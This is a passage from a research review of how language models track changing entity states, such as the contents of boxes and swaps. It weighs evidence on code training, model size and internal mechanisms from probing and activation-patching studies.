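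WMIP also varies how many people a question asks about, but its total number of operations rises from 6 to 12 at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. No published study appears to vary the number of entities while holding the operations on the target fixed in a task where changes depend on one another, such as swaps. A simple experiment could do this by keeping the swaps among A, B and C the same and adding D and E, who swap only with each other. The correct answers about A, B and C would not change, so any drop in accuracy on them would come from the extra people and the sentences about them. A third version, with irrelevant sentences of the same length in place of D and E's swaps, would separate the effect of the extra people from that of the longer text.

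## Do code training and model size improve tracking?

CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B scored very differently on the reworded boxes task, but they differ in size, age and training data, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. The idea that training on code matters comes from an earlier comparison by Kim and Schuster. They found that text-davinci-003 could do the boxes task to some extent and GPT-3 davinci couldn't, so they tested four more OpenAI models to find out why.

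| Model | Series | Main training data | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | Mostly text | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Mostly text | Finetuning on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Mostly text | Finetuning on demonstrations and highly rated model outputs |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Text and code | None |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Text and code | Finetuning on demonstrations and highly rated model outputs |
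| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Text and code | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |

The three models trained on code, including code-davinci-002, which had no human feedback, did consistently better than the three GPT-3 models. If human feedback produced the ability, davinci and code-davinci-002 should have failed and the other four models should have succeeded.

This is good evidence that a model doesn't need human feedback to do the task. It is weaker evidence that code training helps, because the code models in the table are all from the GPT-3.5 series and the others are all from GPT-3. Any other change OpenAI made between the two series could have produced the same pattern, and OpenAI hadn't even published the size of the GPT-3.5 models.

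Kim and Schuster suggest that code gives a stronger training signal for tracking than ordinary text does, because writing correct code requires keeping track of variables. They label this idea as speculation. Suppose a program sets x to 4, sets y to x, sets x to 2 and then prints y. The output is 4, and a model can't reliably predict it without keeping the two variables apart. However, most source files don't include their output, so a model would have to learn from less direct evidence, such as which variable the programmer uses next.

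### Adding code to an existing model

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on open models, whose developers publish more about their training. They looked for pairs made up of a base model and a version that a developer had trained further on code, so that the two reportedly differed only in their training data. They used the main boxes dataset and the prompt with two solved examples. Smaller models often left out boxes or didn't follow the required format, so they used software that allowed only well-formed answers.

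| Base model and code model | Size | Effect of the extra code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 7 billion | Small, mostly with zero or one operation on the target |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 13 billion | Clear, including with no operations on the target |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 70 billion | Clear whenever an operation affected the target |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder | 7 billion | Clear |
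| Gemma and CodeGemma | 8 billion | Small, with one or two operations on the target |

The small gains may not reflect any tracking. Once an operation had affected the target box, neither Llama 2 7B nor its code version beat the random baseline. Neither Gemma model beat it after more than two operations.

Kim and colleagues see signs that both model size and the amount of code training matter. DeepSeek-Coder had 2 trillion tokens of additional training and Code Llama had 500 billion, which could explain why DeepSeek-Coder improved so much more at the 7-billion-parameter size. But the two models come from different developers and started from different base models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of code.

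In the 13-billion-parameter pair, the extra training improved performance even on boxes that no operation had affected. A model can answer questions about those boxes by copying, so part of the improvement was in retrieval. Llama 2 70B already did about as well as possible on such questions before the extra training. Its improvement therefore came from boxes whose contents had changed, which is the study's clearest evidence that the extra training improved tracking itself.

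Kim and colleagues note that developers now routinely include some code when they train general-purpose models, citing Llama 2 as one example. So each pair compares a model probably trained on some code with one trained on much more, rather than with one trained on none.

### Math and alignment tuning

If code helps because it is highly structured, mathematical text might help too. Prakash and colleagues had reported in 2024 that FLoat, a version of Llama 7B finetuned on arithmetic, was better at entity tracking than Llama 7B itself. But as Drożdż and Heilbron point out, their version of the boxes task contained no changes of state, so in the terms used here it tested binding. On the full task, Kim and colleagues found almost no difference:

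| Model | No operations on the target | At least one | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 97.93% | 4.34% | 28.67% |
| FLoat 7B | 89.33% | 5.85% | 27.55% |

Both models behave much like a stateless baseline, and neither beat the random baseline on questions where an operation had affected the target. The figures imply that about 26% of the questions had no such operation, and that each model earned most of its overall score on those questions. Llama scored higher overall, although FLoat was slightly better on the questions that require tracking.

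Other math models did no better. OpenMathMistral, a version of Mistral 7B finetuned on 1.8 million solutions to math problems, mostly did worse than Mistral. DeepSeek-Math did about as well as DeepSeek-Coder, the model it was built on. Llemma 34B, a version of Code Llama 34B with additional math training, scored 47.86% on questions with at least one operation on the target, compared with 45.46% for Code Llama.

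These results don't prove that math is less useful than code. OpenMathMistral was trained on far less math data than the 500 billion tokens used to train Code Llama. DeepSeek-Math had a more comparable 120 billion tokens of math, but both it and Llemma started from models already trained on code, which may have given them most of the available benefit. No model in the study was trained on a large amount of extra math without extra code.

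Alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions, helped the base models, especially the smaller ones. Among the code models, it improved CodeGemma and the smallest Code Llama, did not help DeepSeek-Coder, and made some of the other Code Llama models worse. But the best model in the study, Code Llama 70B-Instruct, had both code training and alignment tuning. It scored 64.9% on questions with at least one operation on the target.

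Tuning may help a model use abilities it already has. That would fit the story experiment by Drożdż and Heilbron, in which tuning improved generated answers but not results based on comparing probabilities. If so, some of a base model's errors on the box task come from difficulty producing an answer, and gains from any further training could partly reflect better answering rather than better tracking.

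### Would extra text have helped as much?

Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder were trained on more code than their base models, but they also had more training overall. The study doesn't include a control for this, such as a copy of Llama 2 13B trained on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) also object that comparing pairs like Llama 2 and Code Llama can't control for the total volume of data. The comparison also treats code as either present or absent, so it can't show how much code is enough.

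The math models Llemma, DeepSeek-Math and OpenMathMistral all had further training, but none did much better on the boxes task than the model it came from. This makes it less likely that the code models improved just because they had more training, but it doesn't rule that out. Math data is a poor substitute for ordinary text, and OpenMathMistral and DeepSeek-Math were trained on much less math than Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder were on code.

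Petty and colleagues ran the missing control themselves, though on other tasks. They trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch, with five random starting points for each mixture of web text and code. In one setting the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the other, every model read the same 132 billion tokens of text and the researchers added code on top. If $m$ is the share of code in the final mixture, the total is then

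$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m},$$

so a mixture that is half code has 264 billion tokens. For each of these larger mixtures they also trained models on the same total amount of text alone.

Petty and colleagues then finetuned the models on tasks that test whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. In COGS, the model must produce the logical form of an English sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake". COGS-vf uses a simpler notation. Some test items put a known word in a new role, for example "hedgehog" as a subject when it had only been an object in training. Others put a known phrase in a new position. In a third task, the model turns active sentences into passive ones. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when training grows from 132 to 264 billion tokens, calculated from the lines they fitted to their results.

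| Task | Extra tokens are code | Extra tokens are text |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, known word in a new role | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| COGS-vf, known word in a new role | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| COGS-vf, known phrase in a new position | +8.3 | −2.4 |
| Active to passive | −13.2 | −9.7 |

In the first two rows, extra text helps almost as much as extra code. A study that compared only the smaller model with the code model would have attributed gains to code that mostly come from more data. In the third row, the gain does seem specific to code. Distinguishing these two cases requires the text-only models. The boxes results could reflect either the effect of more data or an effect specific to code.

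The results are also relevant to the objection that code training helps with the boxes task only because that task looks like a program. Code training improved performance when the output was a logical formula and reduced it when the output was English. Petty and colleagues checked whether the code models were just better at producing well-formed formulas, using balanced parentheses as a rough measure, and found that in general they weren't. The gains came from assigning the right participants to the right roles, which is much closer to tracking than formatting is.

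The team also ran tasks from BIG-bench, the collection that includes shuffled objects, but didn't report a separate score for that task. The score would probably have been uninformative, because ChatGPT scored at chance on shuffled objects without solved examples, and a model with 374 million parameters would hardly have done better. Accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic generally rose with the share of code, so a code-trained model could do better on tests such as WMIP, in which people gain and lose points, by adding more accurately.

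Across the multiple-choice BIG-bench tasks, with total data held constant, more code made the effects more varied and improved the top quarter of them, but the average effect was not statistically significant. This result is weaker than the general benefit Petty and colleagues claim in their discussion, and it gives no reason to assume a gain on an untested task.

Two experiments from 2024, described by Petty and colleagues, also leave the question open. Ma and colleagues found that code helped with several kinds of reasoning, but they trained their code model on more data (about 42 billion tokens, compared with about 26.5 billion for the text models). Aryabumi and colleagues held the amount of data constant, but they studied reasoning and language tasks in general. They found that performance on natural-language tasks declined once more than a quarter of the data was code.

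### The one controlled result on tracking

An older experiment comes closest to testing tracking directly. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) asked whether developers who run short of text could make up the shortfall with code. They trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens each, replacing different shares of the web text with Python. Because the total was fixed, models given more code did not get more training.

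Averaged over 19 natural-language tasks, performance did not drop until half of the data was code. On two of the tasks, it rose sharply as soon as the data included any code. One of these was bAbI, which includes the stories about people moving between places. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that code may have taught the models to track states over long distances, and Kim and colleagues cite the result as support for their own hypothesis.

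The scores depend heavily on which web text the models read alongside the code:

| Web text | bAbI score with no Python | bAbI score with 50% Python |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| OSCAR | 15.5 | 15.9 |

Adding code to the training data seems to make a large difference when the rest of the data comes from C4, a heavily cleaned collection of web pages. It makes almost no difference with OSCAR, another web collection, where the model trained without added Python did slightly better than the C4 model trained on half Python. This suggests that added code isn't necessary for this kind of tracking.

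One possible explanation is that OSCAR already contains some code. Petty and colleagues mention that the cleaning rules for C4 deliberately remove text that looks like code, so a C4 model may lack the exposure to code that most web text provides. Another is that the C4 model failed for a reason unrelated to tracking. Its score of exactly zero is odd, because a model that named any place from the story would sometimes be right. The model may not have answered in the expected form, and a little code may have been enough to fix this. The bAbI score also covers more than tracking, and 15 is low in any case.

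In the more recent *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on four data mixtures containing 0%, 6.1%, 7.1% and 12% code. None of their ten benchmarks, which cover reading, science, common sense and word prediction, tests entity tracking. The mixtures also differ in how much math and academic writing they contain, so comparing them on a tracking test wouldn't isolate the effect of code.

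The main experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues does suggest another way that code could help. Before the ordinary training, they gave some of their models a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved pairs of brackets. Later performance improved only after warm-ups that made the models better at retrieving items from far back in a text. They measured this ability by having a model repeat a list of nouns it had read earlier. They found no consistent link with grammar, although earlier researchers thought that such a warm-up taught models something about grammatical structure.

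Code might help with the boxes task in the same way. Programs often use a name long after defining it, so training on them could improve long-range retrieval without teaching a model to update anything. That would explain the better copying in the 13-billion-parameter Llama pair. It fits the 70-billion-parameter pair less well, because copying there was already close to perfect, but better retrieval could still help a model find the operations it has to apply.

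No study appears to have trained models from scratch on different shares of code, with the total amount of training held constant, and then tested them on the boxes task. The evidence that code helps therefore comes mainly from the large Llama pairs and DeepSeek-Coder. I would be surprised if ordinary text alone accounted for all of those gains, but the published results don't rule it out.

### 13 billion parameters or 410 million?

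Size alone isn't enough for the boxes task, since GPT-3 failed it with 175 billion parameters. A large size isn't necessary either, because transformers with at most 16 million parameters learned the task when Fagnou and colleagues trained them only on boxes. The remaining question is whether a larger model does better than a smaller one after the same general training.

The clearest evidence on model size comes from the Pythia models, which share their training data and differ mainly in size. On the two-way story test, Drożdż and Heilbron's fitted trend implies that each doubling of model size raised the odds of a correct answer by about 35% for Pythia, and by about 28% for OLMo 2 when its largest model is excluded. Size therefore helps on this test, though it is unclear how much the test measures tracking rather than binding.

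The two studies report minimum model sizes for different achievements, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Drożdż and Heilbron's own threshold is 410 million parameters. They summarize the boxes research as requiring 13 billion parameters with 500 billion extra tokens of code, or 7 billion with 2 trillion.

| | Boxes | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A clear gain over the base model on boxes that operations affected | Matching average human accuracy, 79.3% |
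| Question | What does this box contain? | Where is this object? |
| Answer | The model generates a complete list | The model gives the true continuation a higher probability than a false one |
| Chance | Falls as more objects become candidates | 50% |

The effect of the scoring is easy to estimate. Suppose a model can judge whether a given object is in a given place with accuracy $a$, and that $k$ objects are candidates for a box. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability

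$$A_{\text{list}} = a^k.$$

A model that matched the human average of 79.3% on single judgments would get every judgment right in 50% of lists with three candidates and 31% of lists with five. Guessing would give 12.5% and 3%. The same skill can therefore look human-level when single judgments are scored and mediocre when whole lists are scored.

Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low scores, though. Llama 7B got 4.34% of boxes right when at least one operation had affected them. With three candidates, that would mean an accuracy of about 35% on each object, which is worse than guessing and too low to result from occasional slips in long lists. The model got nearly 98% of the untouched boxes right, so it could produce a correct list in the required format. It seems mostly to have repeated the initial contents.

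A model that generates the old contents of a box might also fail a two-way choice between the old and new contents, because it usually assigns the old ones a higher probability. It would do much better if the false option were something the text never linked to the box. Most of the false continuations in the published story examples are of this easier kind, which could lower the model size needed to pass without any difference in tracking.

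Much of the disagreement disappears when models have to generate an answer to the story questions. In that format, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models passed the human average only between 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the Code Llama results become clear at 13 billion. The match is partly a coincidence, because both studies tested only a few sizes and the models had different training, but it shows how much the 410-million figure depends on the answer format.

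The kind of question also matters. In the story about Mia, the pen and the wallet both end up in the small box. A model can locate the wallet using only the sentence in which Mia puts it there. To list what the box contains, it has to combine that sentence with an earlier one about the pen and leave out the coin. Asking what containers hold in the existing stories would show how much of the gap comes from the kind of question and how much from the wording of the texts.

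### Did the small story models learn from code?

Drożdż and Heilbron present the 410-million-parameter result as a challenge to the importance of code, since Pythia was trained on just 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language. But Pythia's training data, the Pile, includes code from GitHub, and OLMo 2's data includes code too. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate code's contribution.

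They don't give the Pile's share of code, but even if it were a tenth, Pythia's 300-billion-token training run would have included only 30 billion tokens of code, about a seventeenth of the extra training that went into Code Llama. The story result is therefore evidence that a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of tokens of code, at least for a two-way test that it can largely pass by binding. The experiment can't show whether a model could learn to track entities without any code, because every model in it was trained on some.

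It would be better to examine the C4 models that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained, since their training data nominally contains no code. Even then, code and English wouldn't be perfectly separated. Petty and colleagues warn that some code probably survives the cleaning of C4, and that code files contain plenty of English in their comments.

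## Does a correct answer show that the model kept a running state?

Training on more code or adding parameters may help a model answer correctly more often, but the score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. It could keep a running state by recording what every box contains and updating the record at each operation, or it could wait for the question and then gather the relevant sentences.

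Suppose Box 1 contains an apple, Box 2 contains a key, and the question after three operations is what Box 2 contains.

| Text | Running state | Gathering for Box 2, after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Initial description | Box 1: apple. Box 2: key. | Start with the key |
| The coin goes into Box 1 | Box 1: apple, coin. Box 2: key. | Skip |
| The apple moves from Box 1 to Box 2 | Box 1: coin. Box 2: apple, key. | Add the apple |
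| The key comes out of Box 2 | Box 1: coin. Box 2: apple. | Drop the key |
| Answer | apple | apple |

The two strategies would give the same answer to every question in the main boxes dataset, because the operations there name the objects they move. Even a perfect score could therefore come from either strategy.

In this example, the gathering solver can even ignore the order of the sentences. If $I$ is the set of objects that start in the target box, $A$ the objects that later enter it and $R$ the objects that leave it, the answer is

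$$(I \cup A) \setminus R,$$

or everything that was ever in the box minus everything that left. This rule goes wrong only when an object leaves the box and later returns.

A model that writes down the state after each operation keeps a running state in the text, but it may not have already worked out the same values internally. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for such values in Qwen2.5-7B on two-step arithmetic problems, where the model has to find b before it can find a. The results gave no evidence that the model had the value of b before it wrote the steps, and it computed b from the original numbers as it wrote. One of the tests was inconclusive, and arithmetic isn't entity tracking, but the result is a reason not to treat success with written steps as evidence that a model also keeps a running state internally.

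### What happens inside models on the boxes task

Tang and colleagues tried to find out which strategy pretrained models use when they answer directly. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated parts of the study with Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

Tang and colleagues trained probes on the vectors for the last word of the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the". Some probes had to identify which box held each object. In CodeLlama, these were right for less than 30% of the objects in the text, compared with about 12% by chance. Other probes only had to tell whether each object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence, and they were right almost 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects information about one box once that box is named, rather than building a record of all the boxes as it reads.

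The 90% figure overstates how well the probes worked. With seven boxes, most objects in the text are outside the target box, so a probe that always answered "not here" would be right more than 80% of the time. At the last word, the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they picked out were there. At the box numbers inside the operation sentences, where a running state should already be up to date, these figures were only 29% and 13%.

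The researchers also considered whether the model works through the operations on the target box one at a time in successive layers. If so, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but the probes showed no such order.

These results are limited because the probes were linear and could miss a state that the model stores in a more complicated form. Tang and colleagues also used the format in which the model continues the text, although Llama-3.1-70B is much more accurate with solved examples. Their study gives some evidence that solved examples can change how a model handles removals.

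### Adding and removing objects

CodeLlama handles "Put the watch into Box 1" much as it handles a line of the initial description. It links the watch to Box 1 and, when asked about the box, retrieves the watch along with the box's initial contents.

Removing works differently, as the study's main intervention shows. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read from a word's vector $h$ whether an object was in a box, had been there and left, or had never been there. They then replaced $h$ with $h - Ph$, where $Ph$ is the part of the vector the probe relies on, and let the model answer. They did this one layer at a time, on items the model had originally answered correctly.

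In "Remove the jar from Box 2", erasing this information at the word "jar" in an early layer often brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore seems to mark the jar as removed without using the information about which box it left. But for objects that someone had put into a box, erasing the information at the box number made the model leave them out of the answer.

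A mark that doesn't depend on the box should cause predictable mistakes. To look for them, Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items for each of three situations, including the two-pill test described earlier. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
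| Two objects with the same name | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The pill leaves Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An object that comes back | The peach leaves Box 1, then goes into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

When the models made these mistakes on the hat and pill items, erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of cases. That is good evidence that the mark caused many of the errors.

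The hat items are the weakest of the three as a test of tracking because they contain an impossible instruction. A sensible reader might assume that the writer got the box number wrong and meant the hat to be removed. The pill items have only one reasonable answer. Llama, the larger model, almost never failed the peach items, so it can't be treating every removal as permanent. It must make some use of the later sentence that puts the peach into Box 0.

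Tang and colleagues' findings also affect how to interpret the decline formula for accuracy curves. The formula assumes that a model handles operations one at a time, each correctly with probability $q$. If a model instead combines all the relevant sentences at the end, a falling curve may reflect the difficulty of combining more sentences.

### One swap, applied late

Oh and Demberg studied the same question for swaps, using their example of boxes holding a rabbit, a sock and a toy. They tested four instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

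Oh and Demberg gave a model two versions of a text and copied its vectors from one run into the other. If the model stored the new arrangement as soon as it read the swap, the vectors at the end of the swap sentence should carry the new contents of all three boxes. Copying those vectors mainly affected the answer about one box. Copying the vectors from the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect and changed the answers about all the boxes. They conclude that the models keep the original pairs and redirect the lookup when the question arrives, so that when asked about Box R, the models look up what Box S held at the start.

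Redirecting a lookup once gives the same answers as the last-partner rule from the HandSwap results, and that rule can fail from the second swap on. Oh and Demberg's main experiments used one swap, so they don't show whether the models can redirect a lookup twice. An inability to do so would explain Llama 3 70B's sharp drop at the second swap, but Oh and Demberg tested smaller models on a different task.

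However, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that replacing a model's internal state at a boundary in the text transferred the result of a series of swaps, which suggests that some models do store at least part of the result before they answer. Models may also differ in which strategy they use, or use both at once.

### What models learn from permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models directly on tracking. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, of either three or five items, and finetuned Pythia and GPT-2 models on most of them to give the arrangement after every permutation. They found no evidence that the models derived each arrangement from the one before, even though the task seems to require a running state.

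A transformer's depth helps explain why. If each update can only be computed after the previous one, every operation needs its own layer. A model with $L$ layers could then follow at most about $L$ operations in a single pass. The Pythia model used in most of the experiments has 12 layers.

Some of the trained models used what Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm, which groups permutations in pairs as described earlier, with one round per layer. The model gets the arrangement after four permutations without using the arrangement after three. Each layer doubles the number of permutations the model can cover, so 12 layers could in principle cover $2^{12} = 4{,}096$.

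Other models used a parity-associative algorithm. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to make. As a shortcut, the model first counts the odd permutations in the text, which rules out half of the possible arrangements and leaves 3 of 6 for three items or 60 of 120 for five. It then combines neighboring permutations to find the right arrangement among those that remain.

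Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, then their accuracy dropped steeply. Models with the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer sequences, and they began to get the arrangement and its parity wrong at the same length. Models with the parity shortcut got the arrangement wrong sooner but kept the parity right for longer, so in that range their wrong answers tended to fall in the correct half of the possibilities. A benchmark could detect this difference by recording the parity of each wrong answer, but would miss it if it recorded only whether each answer was right.

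In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed which algorithm a model learned. Two models with the same architecture, data and accuracy on 100 permutations can therefore use different algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either algorithm for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found no sign of such layer-by-layer combination on the boxes task, and suspect that naming the objects in each operation makes it unnecessary.

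### Boxes that never change

Some studies of "entity tracking" use tasks in which nothing changes. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) adapted the boxes task by describing seven boxes and then asking about one of them, with no operations in between. A baseline that keeps no running state would score 100% on these questions. Llama 7B got 66% right, and two versions finetuned on arithmetic got 82%.

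The study is about binding, and its results help explain how a model looks up an object. Tang and colleagues found that adding an object relies on a similar mechanism. But the gain from 66% to 82% is not evidence that arithmetic training improves tracking. The same caution applies to other binding studies, such as the one by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

### Which tests could tell the strategies apart?

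Questions about an intermediate state, like those in Hou and colleagues' WMIP test, show whether a model can stop at the right point, but high accuracy on them does not prove that the model kept a running state. If the question is what Box 2 contained after the second operation, a gathering solver can ignore every later operation, while a solver that keeps only the latest state would have lost the answer.

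Putting the question before the text may be more revealing. The model can then follow the target from the start, which should help little if it already tracks every box but could help a lot if it normally waits for the question. The comparison would be imperfect, because an early question might also help by telling the model what kind of task to expect.

Researchers could also ask about every box in the same text and check whether the answers are consistent. If a model reads all its answers from one stored record, a mistake in that record should appear consistently across them. A model that gathers sentences separately for each question could easily place the apple in both Box 1 and Box 2, or in neither. Kim and Schuster's dataset already asks about all seven boxes after every operation, so this check needs no new items.

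Operations whose meaning depends on the current state, as in MoveContents and AmbiRef, prevent the simplest kind of gathering. But after "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", a solver could still wait for the question and trace the contents back to Box 1, so a correct answer wouldn't prove that it had kept a running state. Using these items would be a useful next step for studies of model internals, since the operations in Tang and colleagues' experiments always named their objects.

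Testing on sequences longer than any in training can distinguish the two permutation algorithms, but the results are harder to interpret for a pretrained model because researchers rarely know the longest sequence it has seen. Failure doesn't rule out a running state, since the recurrent networks trained on StateBench store one by design and still failed on long chains of exchanges.

In any test, a model may answer wrongly because it failed to recall the text rather than because it failed to update the state. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* separates these causes by asking about an object that the last swap moved, an object that no swap touched, and the wording of the last swap. Another question gives the current state, so the model only has to read it off. The model could still report the events, so its errors came from failing to update the state.

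### Does the strategy matter if the answer is right?

For many uses, only the final answer matters. Someone who asks which box holds the key has no reason to care when the model worked it out. Gathering can also be as good a method as keeping a running state. When every operation names its objects, a careful solver can answer every question by gathering, without spending effort on boxes that nobody asks about.

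Tang and colleagues think a running state helps when a model needs the contents of any box immediately, without going back over the earlier operations. That could matter for a long task with many questions, but the benchmarks discussed here mostly score answers without measuring the computation that produced them.

When real use differs from the test, the strategy matters even to a user who cares only about the final answer. Suppose an assistant deletes a file called "notes" from one folder, and another folder has a file with the same name. A model that handles deletion as CodeLlama handles removal might treat both files as gone. A benchmark in which every file has a different name would not reveal this error.
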